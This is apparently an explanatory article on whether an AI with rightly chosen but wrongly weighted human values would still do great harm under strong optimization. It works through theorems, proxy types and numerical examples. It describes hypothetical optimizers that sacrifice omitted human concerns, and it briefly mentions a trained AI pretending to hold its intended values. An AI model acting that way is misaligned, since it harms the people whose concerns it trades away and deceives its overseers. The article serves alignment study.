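# Whether a mere reweighting of human values is benign under strong optimization

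## What does it mean to get human values right but weight them wrongly?

The fragility of value is the thesis, from the study of AI risk, that a very powerful AI whose values differ only slightly from human ones would bring about a future worth very little by human standards. It matters because nobody has managed to write human values down exactly, and systems that learn them from human judgements pick them up only roughly. An AI with slightly wrong values might lack one of the things people care about, or it might care about all of them, including happiness, fairness and beauty, but weight them differently than people do. It is still disputed whether wrong weights alone would be disastrous or only disappointing.

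### The fragility thesis and its examples

The thesis goes back to *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argues that any future not shaped by a detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He would count a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures and projects he could not understand as a success. But such a future comes about only if something that values it works to create it. A paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI with one pointless goal, takes whatever action yields the most paperclips, and nothing in its values would prompt it to reconsider.

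Yudkowsky supports the claim by imagining minds that are almost right. One has nearly all of human morality but lacks boredom, the human wish not to do the same thing over and over, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it forever. Another knows which feelings people enjoy most but doesn't care what the feelings are about, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third values everything except subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one gap of this kind would be fatal by itself, but not that every one would.

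In each case something is missing entirely. None of the examples is a mind that still gets bored, but only a tenth as easily as people do. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* also considers complete loss, arguing that losing just one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would lose most of the expected value of the future.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is broader than his examples. Later in *Value is Fragile* he warns of human values "disturbed in the wrong dimension", which could cover a change of proportion as well as a deletion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, quotes a still broader statement, in which Yudkowsky imagines mutating an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and expects the value the AI creates to fall off rapidly. The closest thing to a formal argument for this that Carlsmith has seen is "extremal Goodhart", the idea that two ways of scoring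 outcomes can agree over a limited range of familiar cases but disagree when a search reaches the extremes of a much larger range. He notes that this isn't an airtight proof that the score has to be exactly right, and that someone would have to say much more about when and why the agreement breaks down.

Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, observes in *but exactly how complex and fragile* that the stock examples "entirely exclude something", and compares them to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system that has seen many faces also makes errors, but what it draws is usually still very much a face. She guesses that learned values, though somewhat off, would destroy far less than hand-written ones. One commenter on her post doubted the analogy, arguing that a maximizer would look for the bugs in its own model of human morality and exploit them.

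Grace was writing about learned values in general, but her observation can be applied to weights. An AI that gives novelty no weight loses nothing, by its own values, when it gives up the last bit of novelty, whereas an AI that gives novelty a small weight does lose something and so has a reason to keep some. People would then get less novelty than they wanted, but the future would not be a single experience repeated.

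The counterargument is that a small weight can have the same effect as no weight. If each unit of resources adds the same value however many units came before it, a powerful optimizer would put every unit into its top concern, where each adds the most value by the optimizer's own standards, and none into the others. Economists call this a corner solution.

Neither argument holds for every set of values. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a research note, grants that small changes to values usually have small effects, but points out that one tiny change, putting a minus sign in front of the whole specification, produces the worst possible optimized outcome.

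### The terms, on an example with two concerns

In a simple example, an AI divides 100 units of resources between two concerns, A and B. A concern is one thing that is valued, such as happiness or beauty, and its weight is how much it counts relative to the others. People weight A and B equally, but the AI weights them 10 to 1 in favour of A. If *a* units go to A and *b* units to B, and each unit raises its concern by one step, the AI scores the outcome as 10*a* + *b*. An even split scores 550, a split of 90 to 10 scores 910, and 100 to 0 scores 1,000. The marginal value of a unit, meaning the value that one more unit adds, is always 10 in A and 1 in B for this AI. Moving a unit from B to A therefore always raises the score by 9, even when it is the last unit in B.

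An outcome's true value is its value according to the human values the AI was meant to have. In this simplest version it is *a* + *b*, so every split that uses all the resources has a true value of 100. If people's values really were an unweighted sum, they would not mind how the AI divided the resources, and its tenfold error would not harm them.

Wrong weights do damage only where people's own values favour some splits over others. People may favour some splits because they weight their values unequally. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, mention people who value 2*a* + *b* and an AI that values *a* + 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are the amounts put into A and B. With 100 units to divide, people would put everything into A and score 200. The AI puts everything into B, which people score at 100, half of what they could have had. More commonly,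 surely, people want a balance because of diminishing returns, where the fiftieth unit spent on beauty adds less than the first.

An omission is an error in which the AI's values give a human concern no weight. A reweighting, in the strict sense, gives every human concern some positive weight and keeps the form of the values, so only the proportions are wrong. An error of form is a mistake in how the values combine concerns or in how fast the value of each one levels off. If human values level off and the AI's increase linearly, the AI has the form wrong even if it cares about all the same things. Judged by the values of people who want a balance, the linear optimizer in the counterargument therefore has both the wrong weights and the wrong form, and the weights may not be the worse error.

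Weights are also meaningless without specified units. If B is measured in units a tenth as large, each unit is worth a tenth as much, so the AI's weights become 100 to 1 and people's become 10 to 1, although nobody's values have changed. With either choice of units, the AI undervalues B by a factor of ten relative to people.

Reweighting also presupposes that the AI has the values themselves right. If an AI's idea of happiness includes warm feelings about friends who do not exist, it gives weight to something similar to happiness, and the happiness that people had in mind may get no weight. Some errors that look like slightly wrong weights would therefore turn out to be omissions of a value.

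The splits that use all 100 units form the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible outcomes in which no concern can gain unless another loses. An AI that gives every concern a positive weight and optimizes well ends up on the frontier, because it would take any chance to improve one concern without harming another. This guarantee is weak, since the frontier includes a split of 100 to 0 as well as one of 50 to 50.

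Strong optimization means choosing the highest-scoring outcome, or one that scores nearly as high, from a very large range. Cross and colleagues treat optimizing power as a number *k* that can rise without limit. One of their optimizers starts with some probability for each outcome, multiplies it by *e* to the power of *k* times the outcome's score, and rescales the results to add up to one. At *k* = 0 the probabilities stay the same. If two outcomes start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other at *k* = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at *k* = 10. A difference in score that barely affects a weak optimizer's behaviour can therefore determine what a strong one does.

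### How an objective can fall short

A proxy is an objective that stands in for true value. The philosopher Sven Neth distinguishes several kinds in *Against Proxy Optimization*, and results about one kind do not automatically apply to another.

A *subset proxy* omits some of our concerns. Neth's example is a university department that wants good research and maximizes its number of publications, regardless of whether the papers are original or significant. Most of what he proves is about subset proxies. A theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows that fully optimizing such a proxy pushes every omitted concern to its lowest possible level.

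A proxy can also include every concern but trade them off wrongly. Neth imagines someone who knows that true value is a weighted sum of two features but does not know the weights, and who maximizes the unweighted sum. Cross and colleagues call objectives of this kind *tradeoff proxies*. Their definition allows the AI's score to be any continuous function that rises with each concern, so it covers scores with the wrong functional form as well as those with the wrong weights. They describe a restaurant run by an AI whose objectives are the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and which has accurate data on both. At least one tradeoff proxy scores highest when the kitchen makes as many meals as it can and satisfaction drops to nothing. The result establishes that such a proxy exists but, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, not how likely training is to produce one. Estimating that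 likelihood would require a probability distribution over the values that an AI might end up with.

A *correlated proxy* tracks something that people may not care about for its own sake but that tends to go along with what they do care about. Neth warns that this correlation may vanish under optimization. Because the objective omits what people do care about, the optimizer will trade it away, so a correlated proxy under strong optimization resembles an omission much more than a reweighting.

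Real objectives do not come labelled as subset proxies or correlated proxies. A school that maximizes test scores is using a subset proxy if the knowledge that tests measure is one part of education, and a correlated proxy if good scores are only a sign of a good education.

### What would count as benign

Calling an error benign can mean that the neglected concern survives, that little true value is lost compared with the best achievable outcome, or only that people end up no worse off than they are now. The same outcome can pass one of these tests and fail another, as an example from Neth shows.

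In it, people care about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither of which can fall below zero, and true value is *x* + *y*. Limited resources require that 2^*x* + 2^*y* be at most 20, so each additional unit of happiness or beauty takes twice as many resources as the one before. Neth compares the true optimum with an AI that maximizes happiness alone. He does not work out the case of an AI that weights happiness 10 to 1 over beauty, but it follows from the same constraint. At that AI's optimum, a small amount of extra resources must add the same weighted value whether it goes to happiness or beauty. The resources needed for a small gain are proportional to 2^*x* for happiness and 2^*y* for beauty, so 2^*x* must be ten times 2^*y*. Since the two add up to 20, 2^*y* is 20/11, or about 1.82, and 2^*x* is about 18.18. Taking base-2 logarithms gives the middle row of the table.

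| What the AI maximizes | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* (the true values) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 10*x* + *y* (reweighting) | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| *x* (omission) | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Reweighting leaves beauty at about a quarter of its ideal level, while omission eliminates it. Reweighting falls short of the best achievable outcome by 1.60 and omission by 2.40, a difference of degree. Neth calls this shortfall ideal proxy loss. His actual proxy loss compares the outcome with the status quo, so it depends on the starting point. If people begin with happiness and beauty both at 3, for a true value of 6, both AIs make things worse. If they begin with both at 2, for a true value of 4, both AIs make things better, including the one that eliminates beauty.

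Even with the omission, almost two thirds of the achievable value remains, far from the ruin that Yudkowsky describes. If values simply add up, losing one concern leaves the others as valuable as before. The whole future becomes worthless only if losing one concern also makes the others worthless, as would arguably happen if no one existed to experience anything.

Percentages of value can mislead, because a value scale has no natural zero and the percentages change when the zero moves. The resource-equivalent loss is a more robust measure. It is the share of all resources that could be wasted, with the rest used ideally, for the same loss in true value. An ideal planner could reach 5.05 with happiness and beauty both at about 2.52, using roughly 11.5 of the budget of 20. The reweighting is therefore as bad as wasting a little over two fifths of the budget. The omission is as bad as wasting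 about 56 per cent of it.

Much of the disagreement over fragility comes from people applying different standards. Grace hopes for a future that people would recognize as "a wondrous utopia", even if it isn't the best one imaginable. Such a future would easily be better than the present, but it may still fall far short of what was possible. This is possible because an AI able to reshape the future would have far more resources than people have now, so even a badly skewed division of them could serve every concern better than today. The research group Forethought instead compares outcomes with the best achievable one. Its *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) builds on an earlier argument that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable value. It rejects the inference that mostly great futures must therefore be very unlikely, using aircraft as an analogy. Few ways of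 shaping metal make a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because their designers were aiming at flight.

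## Why is a concern that was left out driven to its minimum?

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, considers a system that optimizes a function of many variables when its objective depends on only some of them. Such a system will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. He compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford reprinted a longer passage in which Russell adds that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to acquire physical and computational resources because they help it succeed at its task. Anything the objective ignores is a convenient source of these resources.

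Economists had already studied a similar problem with human workers. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces this work to Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that people shift their effort toward measurable tasks.

### A proof that omitted concerns fall to the floor

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which a robot changes the world on a human's behalf. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for the level of each concern, and the human prefers every number to be higher. Raising the level of any concern uses more resources, and total resource use has to stay within a fixed limit. Each concern also has a minimum level. The human gives the robot a proxy that depends on only some of the concerns, and the robot changes the world until the proxy is as high as the resource limit allows. The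 robot can take any route, provided that every state along the way stays within the limit.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted concern is at its minimum there. This holds for any continuous proxy that increases with each concern it includes. Suppose the final state left an omitted concern slightly above its minimum. The robot could lower that concern a little, which would free resources without changing the proxy, since the proxy doesn't depend on it. The robot could then use those resources to increase one of the concerns in the proxy, and the proxy would rise. So the robot could still have improved on that state, which contradicts the assumption that it was final.

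The proof requires that lowering any concern always frees some resources. Outside the model, the same thing sometimes serves two concerns. A beekeeper who cares only about honey gains nothing by reducing the pollination of nearby orchards, because the same bees do both. This protects pollination only until someone finds a way to make honey without bees, which a stronger optimizer is more likely to do.

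### What the omission costs in a worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four things: ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four levels. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the levels can add up to at most 100. Each further increase of 1 in a level therefore uses more of that 100. Going from 0 to 1 uses 1, while going from 6 to 7 uses 13. The example only works if each concern's minimum level is zero, because the square of a negative level would also count toward the 100.

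The ideal is a level of 5 for each of the four concerns, which uses the whole budget and has a true value of 20. But ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only ad revenue and engagement into the proxy. Suppose the robot has raised these two to 7 and lowered the other two to 1. Removing the last unit of diversity then frees 1 unit of the budget, enough to raise ad revenue from 7 to about 7.07, while true value falls from 16 to 15.07. No one who cared about diversity would give up a whole unit of it for 0.07 units of revenue. The robot does so because the proxy leaves diversity out, so any gain in revenue, however small, improves its score. Diminishing returns within the proxy would not prevent this, because they would make the gain smaller but not eliminate it. If the proxy gave diversity some weight, the robot would at least have to compare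 the loss with the gain.

The robot ends up with ad revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the other two concerns at zero. True value is then 14.14, which is 29 per cent below the ideal. The same calculation works for a proxy that includes any number of the four concerns and weights them equally.

| Concerns in the proxy | Level of each included concern | True value | Loss of true value | Resource-equivalent loss |
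|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.00 | 20.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 5.77 | 17.32 | 13% | 25% |
| 2 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 29% | 50% |
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 50% | 75% |

Each omission is as bad as throwing away another quarter of the budget, the share an ideal planner would have spent on that concern. This is a large waste, but even an AI that optimizes only for ad revenue achieves half the possible value, so driving a concern to its minimum is not always a catastrophe.

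Whether people end up worse off than before depends on where they started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start their own run of the example with high diversity and well-being. True value rises, levels off and then falls below its starting level, whichever two concerns the proxy includes. Suppose, for example, that revenue and engagement start at 2 and the other two concerns at 6, for a true value of 16. This takes up 80 units of the budget, so the robot can use the remaining 20 to raise revenue and engagement to 3.74, which brings true value to about 19.5. After that, it has to take resources from diversity and well-being. If it lowers them together, it passes through the ideal, with every concern at 5, and continues until true value has fallen to 14.14.

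If the robot had been forced to leave diversity and well-being at 6, it would have stopped at 19.5, very close to the ideal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the robot cannot change the omitted concerns, and the proxy matches people's values for the rest, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. They admit that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of things. They also prove that people can reach the best outcome by repeatedly changing the proxy so that it always covers the two concerns where a little more spending would do the most and the least good, while everything else stays fixed. Neth objects that this requires measuring every concern, when people usually use a proxy because some concerns can't be measured.

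### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call their first theorem unsurprising and note that the final state may still be optimal. In one of Neth's examples, the levels of two concerns, *x* and *y*, can add up to at most 5, and true value is *x* + 2*y*. An AI that maximizes only *y* puts everything into *y*. If neither level can fall below zero, this also maximizes true value, so leaving out *x* does no harm.

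The second theorem identifies when omitting a concern can reduce true value to any chosen level, however low. If the floor of an omitted concern is low enough, optimizing the proxy will eventually push true value down to that level or below it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds for every level and every proxy that omits something exactly when people's values and the budget together satisfy a compactness condition. For any level of true value, the states that are within budget and at least that good must form a compact set, meaning one that is bounded and includes its own boundary. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that is either over budget or worse than the chosen level. This condition does not depend on the floors.

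Neth's example of happiness *x* and beauty *y*, with its limit of 20 on 2^*x* + 2^*y*, satisfies this condition. Suppose beauty can fall below zero, into ugliness. Compactness guarantees that, among the states within the limit that have a true value of at least 4, one has the most happiness. Solving *x* + *y* = 4 and 2^*x* + 2^*y* = 20 shows that this state has about 4.26 happiness and −0.26 beauty. If beauty can fall below −0.26, an AI that maximizes happiness can get more than 4.26, but every state within the limit that has more happiness than that has a true value below 4. The proof of the second theorem uses the same reasoning for any chosen level of true value, so the outcome gets worse without limit as the minimum for beauty is lowered.

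| Floor of beauty | Happiness | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

When the floor drops from 0 to −10, the AI gains about 0.07 of happiness and people lose 10 of beauty.

The example with *x* + 2*y* does not satisfy compactness. If *x* can fall to −10, an AI that cares only about *y* can raise *y* to 15, and true value goes up from 10 to 20. People value *y* twice as much as *x* no matter how much of each they have, so they are happy to keep giving up *x* for more *y*. An AI that cared only about *x* would raise *x* to 15 and lower *y* to −10, leaving the same people with a true value of −5. Without compactness, whether an omission does harm can depend on which concern is missing.

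Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough for compactness under certain conditions. The value people get from putting slightly more resources into any concern must shrink toward zero as its level rises. Total value and total resource use must each be a sum over the separate concerns, and the resources needed to raise a concern further can't fall toward zero. Under these conditions, as the outcome becomes more lopsided, people gain less from each unit of resources the AI moves to the concern it favours, and what they lose on the other concerns grows relative to that gain.

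### Neth's objections and his replacements

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take their second theorem to guarantee that optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually does harm. Neth raises two objections. One is that the theorem implies harm only if the floors are low enough, and they may not be. People who start with 2 of happiness and 2 of beauty, for instance, gain even from an AI that eliminates beauty. Compactness holds in this case, but beauty's floor of zero is too high for its loss to leave people worse off than they started.

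The other objection is that compactness excludes any values that put a limit on how bad things can get. If true value can never fall below some number, then the set of feasible states at least that good contains every feasible state, including ones where a concern is arbitrarily low. That set is unbounded, so it is not compact. But such a limit hardly protects anyone from a bad proxy. Neth takes the happiness and beauty example and maps *x* + *y* onto a scale from 0 to 1 while keeping the ranking of outcomes the same. Compactness now fails, but the ideal outcome is unchanged and the AI still eliminates beauty. The loss looks trivial on the new scale, where the AI's outcome scores about 0.986 and the ideal 0.999, but it was 36 per cent on the old scale. The resource-equivalent loss does not change, because it depends only on how people rank outcomes.

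Neth replaces compactness with two other conditions. One is *Minimal Balance*, which requires that every outcome that is best by people's own values leaves at least one omitted concern above its floor. By the first theorem, the AI drives all the omitted concerns to their floors, so it misses the best outcome. Neth supports the condition by imagining the concerns as parties bargaining over a fixed amount of resources. A good settlement would not leave every unrepresented party with nothing. The condition can still fail if an omitted concern takes a lot of resources and people don't care about it much. In one of Neth's cases, *x* takes eight times the resources *y* does to reach the same level and matters half as much to people. The best outcome gives *x* nothing, so an AI that omits *x* makes no mistake.

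*Actual Balance* requires that some omitted concern is currently above its floor, and that every feasible outcome with that concern at its floor is worse than what people have now. When both are true, optimizing the proxy must eventually leave people worse off. In the happiness and beauty example, the condition holds for people who start with 3 of each but not for those who start with 2.

Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it. In the recommender example that starts at a value of 16, the robot lowers the value to 14.14, so people lose. Yet an outcome without diversity could be worth as much as 17.32 if the other three concerns shared the budget, and so could an outcome without well-being. Leaving out only one of them therefore need not make people worse off than at the start, but leaving out both does.

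Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already fairly well-rounded, and there may be reasons for the way things are. This reasoning is persuasive for a university department with a fixed staff, but less so for an AI that greatly increases the available resources. If people start with 3 of happiness and 3 of beauty, an AI with a budget of a little over 65 instead of 20 could eliminate beauty and still raise true value above 6.

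### Omissions that more resources cannot repair

More resources would not help if nothing else could make up for the missing concern. Suppose that true value in the same example were happiness multiplied by beauty. People with 3 of each would start at 9. An AI that eliminated beauty would reduce true value to zero, however large the budget became. The first theorem still applies, because its proof uses only the properties of the proxy and the budget. Actual Balance now holds regardless of how many resources the AI has.

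Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, ask how large a target near-best futures are. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a post on the same question, treats the value of a future as a product of many factors, so that doing badly on any one of them loses most of the value. These factors are issues that future decision-makers have to get right, not concerns in an AI's objective, but the same arithmetic applies to both. If nine out of ten factors are perfect and the last is at 10 per cent of its best level, the product is 10 per cent of its maximum, while the average is 91 per cent.

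Yudkowsky's examples of fragile value therefore depend on two claims. One is that a powerful optimizer will give up whatever its values omit, which the first theorem supports. The other is that the omitted concern is essential, and no theorem about optimizers can establish that. This second claim is more convincing for subjective experience than for beauty. People with very little beauty in their lives can still have good lives, so losing beauty would probably reduce the future's value without eliminating it.

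Omitting a concern can also be disastrous when its lowest level is very bad, even if values simply add up. The lowest level of freedom from pain is agony, which is far worse than the dull feed that results from minimal content diversity. Again, how far an optimizer would lower an omitted concern depends on whether doing so frees resources. An egg producer that ignores the welfare of its hens will crowd them as long as crowding saves money, but it won't pay extra to hurt them. The cheapest treatment may be far worse for the hens than never having lived, though not the worst possible.

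## Why might a low weight be enough to protect a concern?

An AI that omits a concern will give up all of it for the smallest gain elsewhere. If the concern has even a low positive weight, the AI will give up some of it only when the gain elsewhere outweighs the loss. In the recommender example, removing the last unit of diversity raises ad revenue by only 0.07. An AI that gives diversity a tenth of the weight of revenue would lose 0.1 to gain 0.07, so it keeps that unit. It might reduce diversity a little, but it would not eliminate it. If it also gives well-being a tenth of the weight, it ends up with revenue and engagement at 7.04 each, and diversity and well-being at 0.70 each.

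### Free and nearly free gains

An AI that gives every concern a positive weight and optimizes well ends up on the Pareto frontier, since improving one concern without harming the others always raises its score. It therefore never destroys something it values unless doing so benefits another concern. If it can build a data centre either on the site of an old cathedral or on equally good land next door, even a tiny weight on beauty is enough to make it build next door. An AI that gives beauty no weight is indifferent between the two sites and might demolish the cathedral.

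A low weight also secures large gains for a concern when they require only small sacrifices elsewhere. An AI that weights A 10 to 1 over B will give up a unit of A whenever this yields more than ten units of B. Suppose the beekeeper could make 1 per cent more honey without bees. If she cares only about honey, she switches, and the neighbouring orchards go unpollinated. If she cares even a little about the orchards, she switches only if the extra honey is worth more to her than the pollination they would lose.

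How well a low weight protects a concern depends on how much the AI must give up elsewhere to serve it. In the example with 100 units of resources, the AI must give up one unit of A for each unit of B. It would give up at most a tenth of a unit, so it produces no B.

### A limit on the loss

Even when the AI neglects a concern completely, the true value people lose can be limited. Suppose true value is a weighted sum of the concerns, where each concern is measured from 0 (its worst feasible level) to 1 (its best) and the weights add up to one. If the AI maximizes the same sum with different weights, the true value lost, compared with the best feasible outcome, is at most the sum of the absolute differences between the AI's weights and people's.

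To prove this, let P be people's best outcome and Q the AI's choice. The AI chose Q, so it must score Q at least as high as P. If people value P more than Q, that loss must therefore come entirely from the disagreement between the two sets of weights. Each concern contributes the difference in its weight times the difference in its level between P and Q. Levels differ by at most 1, so each concern contributes at most the difference in its weight. Adding these contributions gives the limit.

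For example, if people weight A and B at 0.50 each and the AI weights them at 0.55 and 0.45, each weight differs by 0.05 and the AI can lose at most 0.10. Multiplying all the AI's weights by the same number does not change what it chooses, so they can be scaled to 0.50 and 0.41. Only the weight on B then differs, and the limit falls to 0.09.

The AI can actually cause a loss that large. Suppose it has to choose between an outcome with A at 1 and B at 0, and one with A at 0.18 and B at 1. It scores the first at 0.550 and the second at 0.549, so it chooses the first. People value the first at 0.50 and the second at 0.59. A small error in the weights has led the AI to drive B to its minimum, yet people lose only 0.09 overall, because they gain nearly as much from A as they lose from B. The limit applies only to the total loss, so it doesn't protect any particular concern.

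The same calculation gives the largest possible loss for bigger errors, when people weight A and B equally.

| AI's weights, A to B | The same weights, with A scaled to 0.50 | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 9 | 0.50 and 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.50 and 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.50 and 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.50 and 0.005 | 0.495 |
| B omitted | 0.50 and 0 | 0.50 |

These are worst cases, and the actual loss can be much smaller. Suppose the recommender system gives revenue and engagement 10 per cent too much weight and diversity and well-being 10 per cent too little. Revenue and engagement then rise to 5.47 each, while diversity and well-being fall to 4.48 each. True value drops from 20 to 19.90, a loss of 0.10, compared with the maximum loss of 4 calculated from the sum of the differences in weight.

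The limit holds however strong the optimizer is. A weaker optimizer can even do worse, because it has the wrong weights and might also miss the outcome that is best under them. Extremal Goodhart, in which two scores diverge at the extremes, is limited here. Because each concern is confined between 0 and 1, the two scores can never differ by more than the total error in the weights in any feasible outcome. Strength still matters, because a more powerful AI can reach outcomes that are better or worse than any that were feasible before. This widens the range of each concern, and since each weight applies to a whole range, it can also change the size of the error.

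### A guarantee that uses ratios

With many concerns, a limit of 0.10 on losses may give no protection. Suppose a hundred concerns have equal weight and conflict so much that the best feasible outcome scores only 0.05. An AI could then lose the entire 0.05 without exceeding the limit.

A different guarantee covers this case. If the AI's weights are scaled so that none is higher than people's, and none is then lower by more than a factor of *r*, the AI's choice has at least 1/*r* of the true value of people's best outcome. This is because the AI's score for any outcome is at most the outcome's true value and at least 1/*r* of it. The AI's choice scores at least as high as people's best outcome, so its true value is at least that outcome's score, which is at least 1/*r* of that outcome's true value.

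An AI whose proportions are wrong by a factor of two thus achieves at least half of the best feasible value, however many concerns there are. If the AI's weights are 11 to 9 where people's are equal, the guarantee is 82 per cent. For a tenfold error it is only 10 per cent, and the result can be that bad. Suppose people weight B 10 to 1 over A, the AI weights them equally, and only one of the two can be at its best while the other is at its worst. The AI is indifferent, and if it happens to choose A, people get a tenth of the best feasible value. If the AI omits a concern entirely, there is no finite *r*, so this argument gives no guarantee.

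These percentages measure value relative to an imaginary outcome in which every concern is at its worst feasible level. If that outcome is a world full of agony, a world halfway between it and the best outcome may still be horrible.

### How large are the errors likely to be?

Neither guarantee helps much if the errors are large. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that the distance between an AI's values and human values may be small, and that it need not be zero for the future to go well.

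Grace tolerates some distance because people's values differ. They would probably still differ after careful reflection, and even one person might end up with different values depending on how the reflection went. Human values are therefore a region rather than a single point. Grace argues that a future decided by an AI whose values fall inside this region would be no worse in expectation than one decided by other people. This is a weak standard, and she grants that meeting it might still mean a huge loss for someone whose own values would have led to a vastly better future.

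Differences between people can also support the opposite conclusion. *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, a page from AI Impacts, a project that studies the risks of AI, describes a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty today. Given far more power, the utilitarian might replace people with machines that produce pleasure efficiently, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might regard the other's future as a radical loss. Values within the human range would then offer little reassurance, unless people would agree after enough reflection, which AI Impacts leaves open.

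On the size of *d*, Grace points out that people also seem to learn their values partly from examples, so AI training might produce errors about as large as the differences between people. More data would shrink these errors. She sees two things that could make *d* larger. Training uses a finite number of examples, so the fit is never exact. Training might also accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values. Its real values could be almost anything, so it would be a mistake to call them slightly wrong.

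She also says that she cannot describe a slight error that would be catastrophic. One candidate she considers is an AI that "values satisfaction a smidgen more relative to joy than it should". This is a reweighting, and if the values of joy and satisfaction are added together and each has a limited range, the limit on the loss supports her. The limit does not apply to another of her candidates, a slightly different concept of justice, because the AI may have the concept wrong even if it gives it the right weight. In a footnote, she allows that there may be dimensions along which no error is safe.

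In her earlier post on fragility, Grace also argued that the outcome depends heavily on whether an AI takes over suddenly. If its influence grows gradually, people can keep correcting its values, and what happens depends on whether they do so faster than it gains power. Companies and political movements already pursue goals that differ from most people's, and laws and social pressure keep them roughly in line. Grace expects such pressure to work on a narrower range of values when the agents are more capable. Her argument suggests that people could survive an error in an AI's values, but it doesn't show that the error would be any milder.

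### Small by what measure?

A commenter on the earlier post objected that nobody has defined the distance between two sets of values. Two descriptions of a good future might seem almost the same to a person but be far apart in an AI's representation of the world, or the other way round. The commenter argued that under many mathematically simple measures, a good future can be a small distance from a terrible one.

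The limit on the loss uses the sum of the differences in weight, but training minimizes errors on examples and does not directly minimize that sum. Suppose that A and B are at the same level in every training example, because in ordinary life they rise and fall together. An AI that weights them 0.50 and 0.50, one that weights them 0.90 and 0.10, and one that omits B would all give the same scores and fit the data perfectly. A powerful optimizer may find outcomes in which A and B are at different levels, and only then would the scores differ. More data of the same kind would not help training distinguish these AIs, but examples in which A rises and B falls would.

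Another participant in the discussion replied that machine learning is good at learning measures of similarity. Simple rules for recognizing images or speech are fragile too, the participant argued, yet trained systems do well at both. The commenter answered that a system can predict images accurately without grouping them as people do, and that nobody could verify that its concept of human values matched ours. The commenter added that an engineer designing the world's largest bridge would not rely on the record of smaller ones. They were partly addressing different questions, since the participant was predicting what AI systems would probably learn and the commenter wanted a guarantee.

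Critics of the comparison with faces also argue that people can tell at a glance whether a drawing looks like a face, but can't judge every action an AI takes. One bad drawing in a million hardly matters, whereas a single bad decision by a powerful AI could be a disaster. Drawing typical faces also doesn't test what happens when an optimizer searches for the highest score. Researchers who search for the image that makes part of a neural network respond most strongly often get noise and meaningless patterns. Such a network responds strongly to things that people would not count at all, which goes beyond putting the wrong weights on the right features. The result is therefore evidence against trusting learned concepts under strong optimization, but not against the limit on the loss from a pure reweighting.

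A later review of the discussion suggested that the participants were answering different questions. On this view, fragility is how much the value of the outcome changes when one thing changes and the rest of the situation stays the same. Changing the data an AI learns from is different from changing the finished values of a maximizer. The same flawed values may also do less harm in a mild optimizer, or in a society that is good at managing its machines. Two people can therefore agree about how wrong an AI's values are but disagree about whether value is fragile, because one imagines a sudden takeover by a maximizer and the other imagines many AIs under constant correction.

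The commenter preferred to set aside how the AI operates and ask which changes to a score leave its best outcome nearly as good, by the original score, as the original best. The reviewer liked this version but was unsure whether there were good theorems to find. An elementary limit on the loss shows that changing the weights is safe when the changes are small, the concerns are added together, and each has a limited range.

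A published reply to Grace's 2022 arguments accepts a more general version of this result. If an AI's score is close to true value in every possible outcome, whatever the reason, then the outcome the AI scores highest must be nearly as good as the best one possible. But the reply is mainly concerned with values that are almost perfect in simple cases that people easily understand and much less accurate elsewhere.

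### The same limit applies to omissions

Awkwardly, the case for reweighting also limits the loss from omitting a concern altogether. Suppose the AI omits a concern of weight *e* and gets every other weight right. Its score then differs from people's only by *e* times the level of that concern. Since that level can differ by at most 1 between people's best outcome and the AI's choice, the omission lowers people's score by at most *e*.

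Under these assumptions, omitting a concern with a weight of 0.01 causes a loss of at most 0.01. Changing equal weights to 11 to 9 omits nothing but can cause a loss nine times as large. The largest possible loss also doesn't jump when a low weight becomes zero. When people weight A and B equally, an AI that weights them 100 to 1 can lose 0.495, and an AI that omits B can lose 0.50. If omissions are far more dangerous than reweightings, it must be because the errors are larger or because the values don't fit these assumptions.

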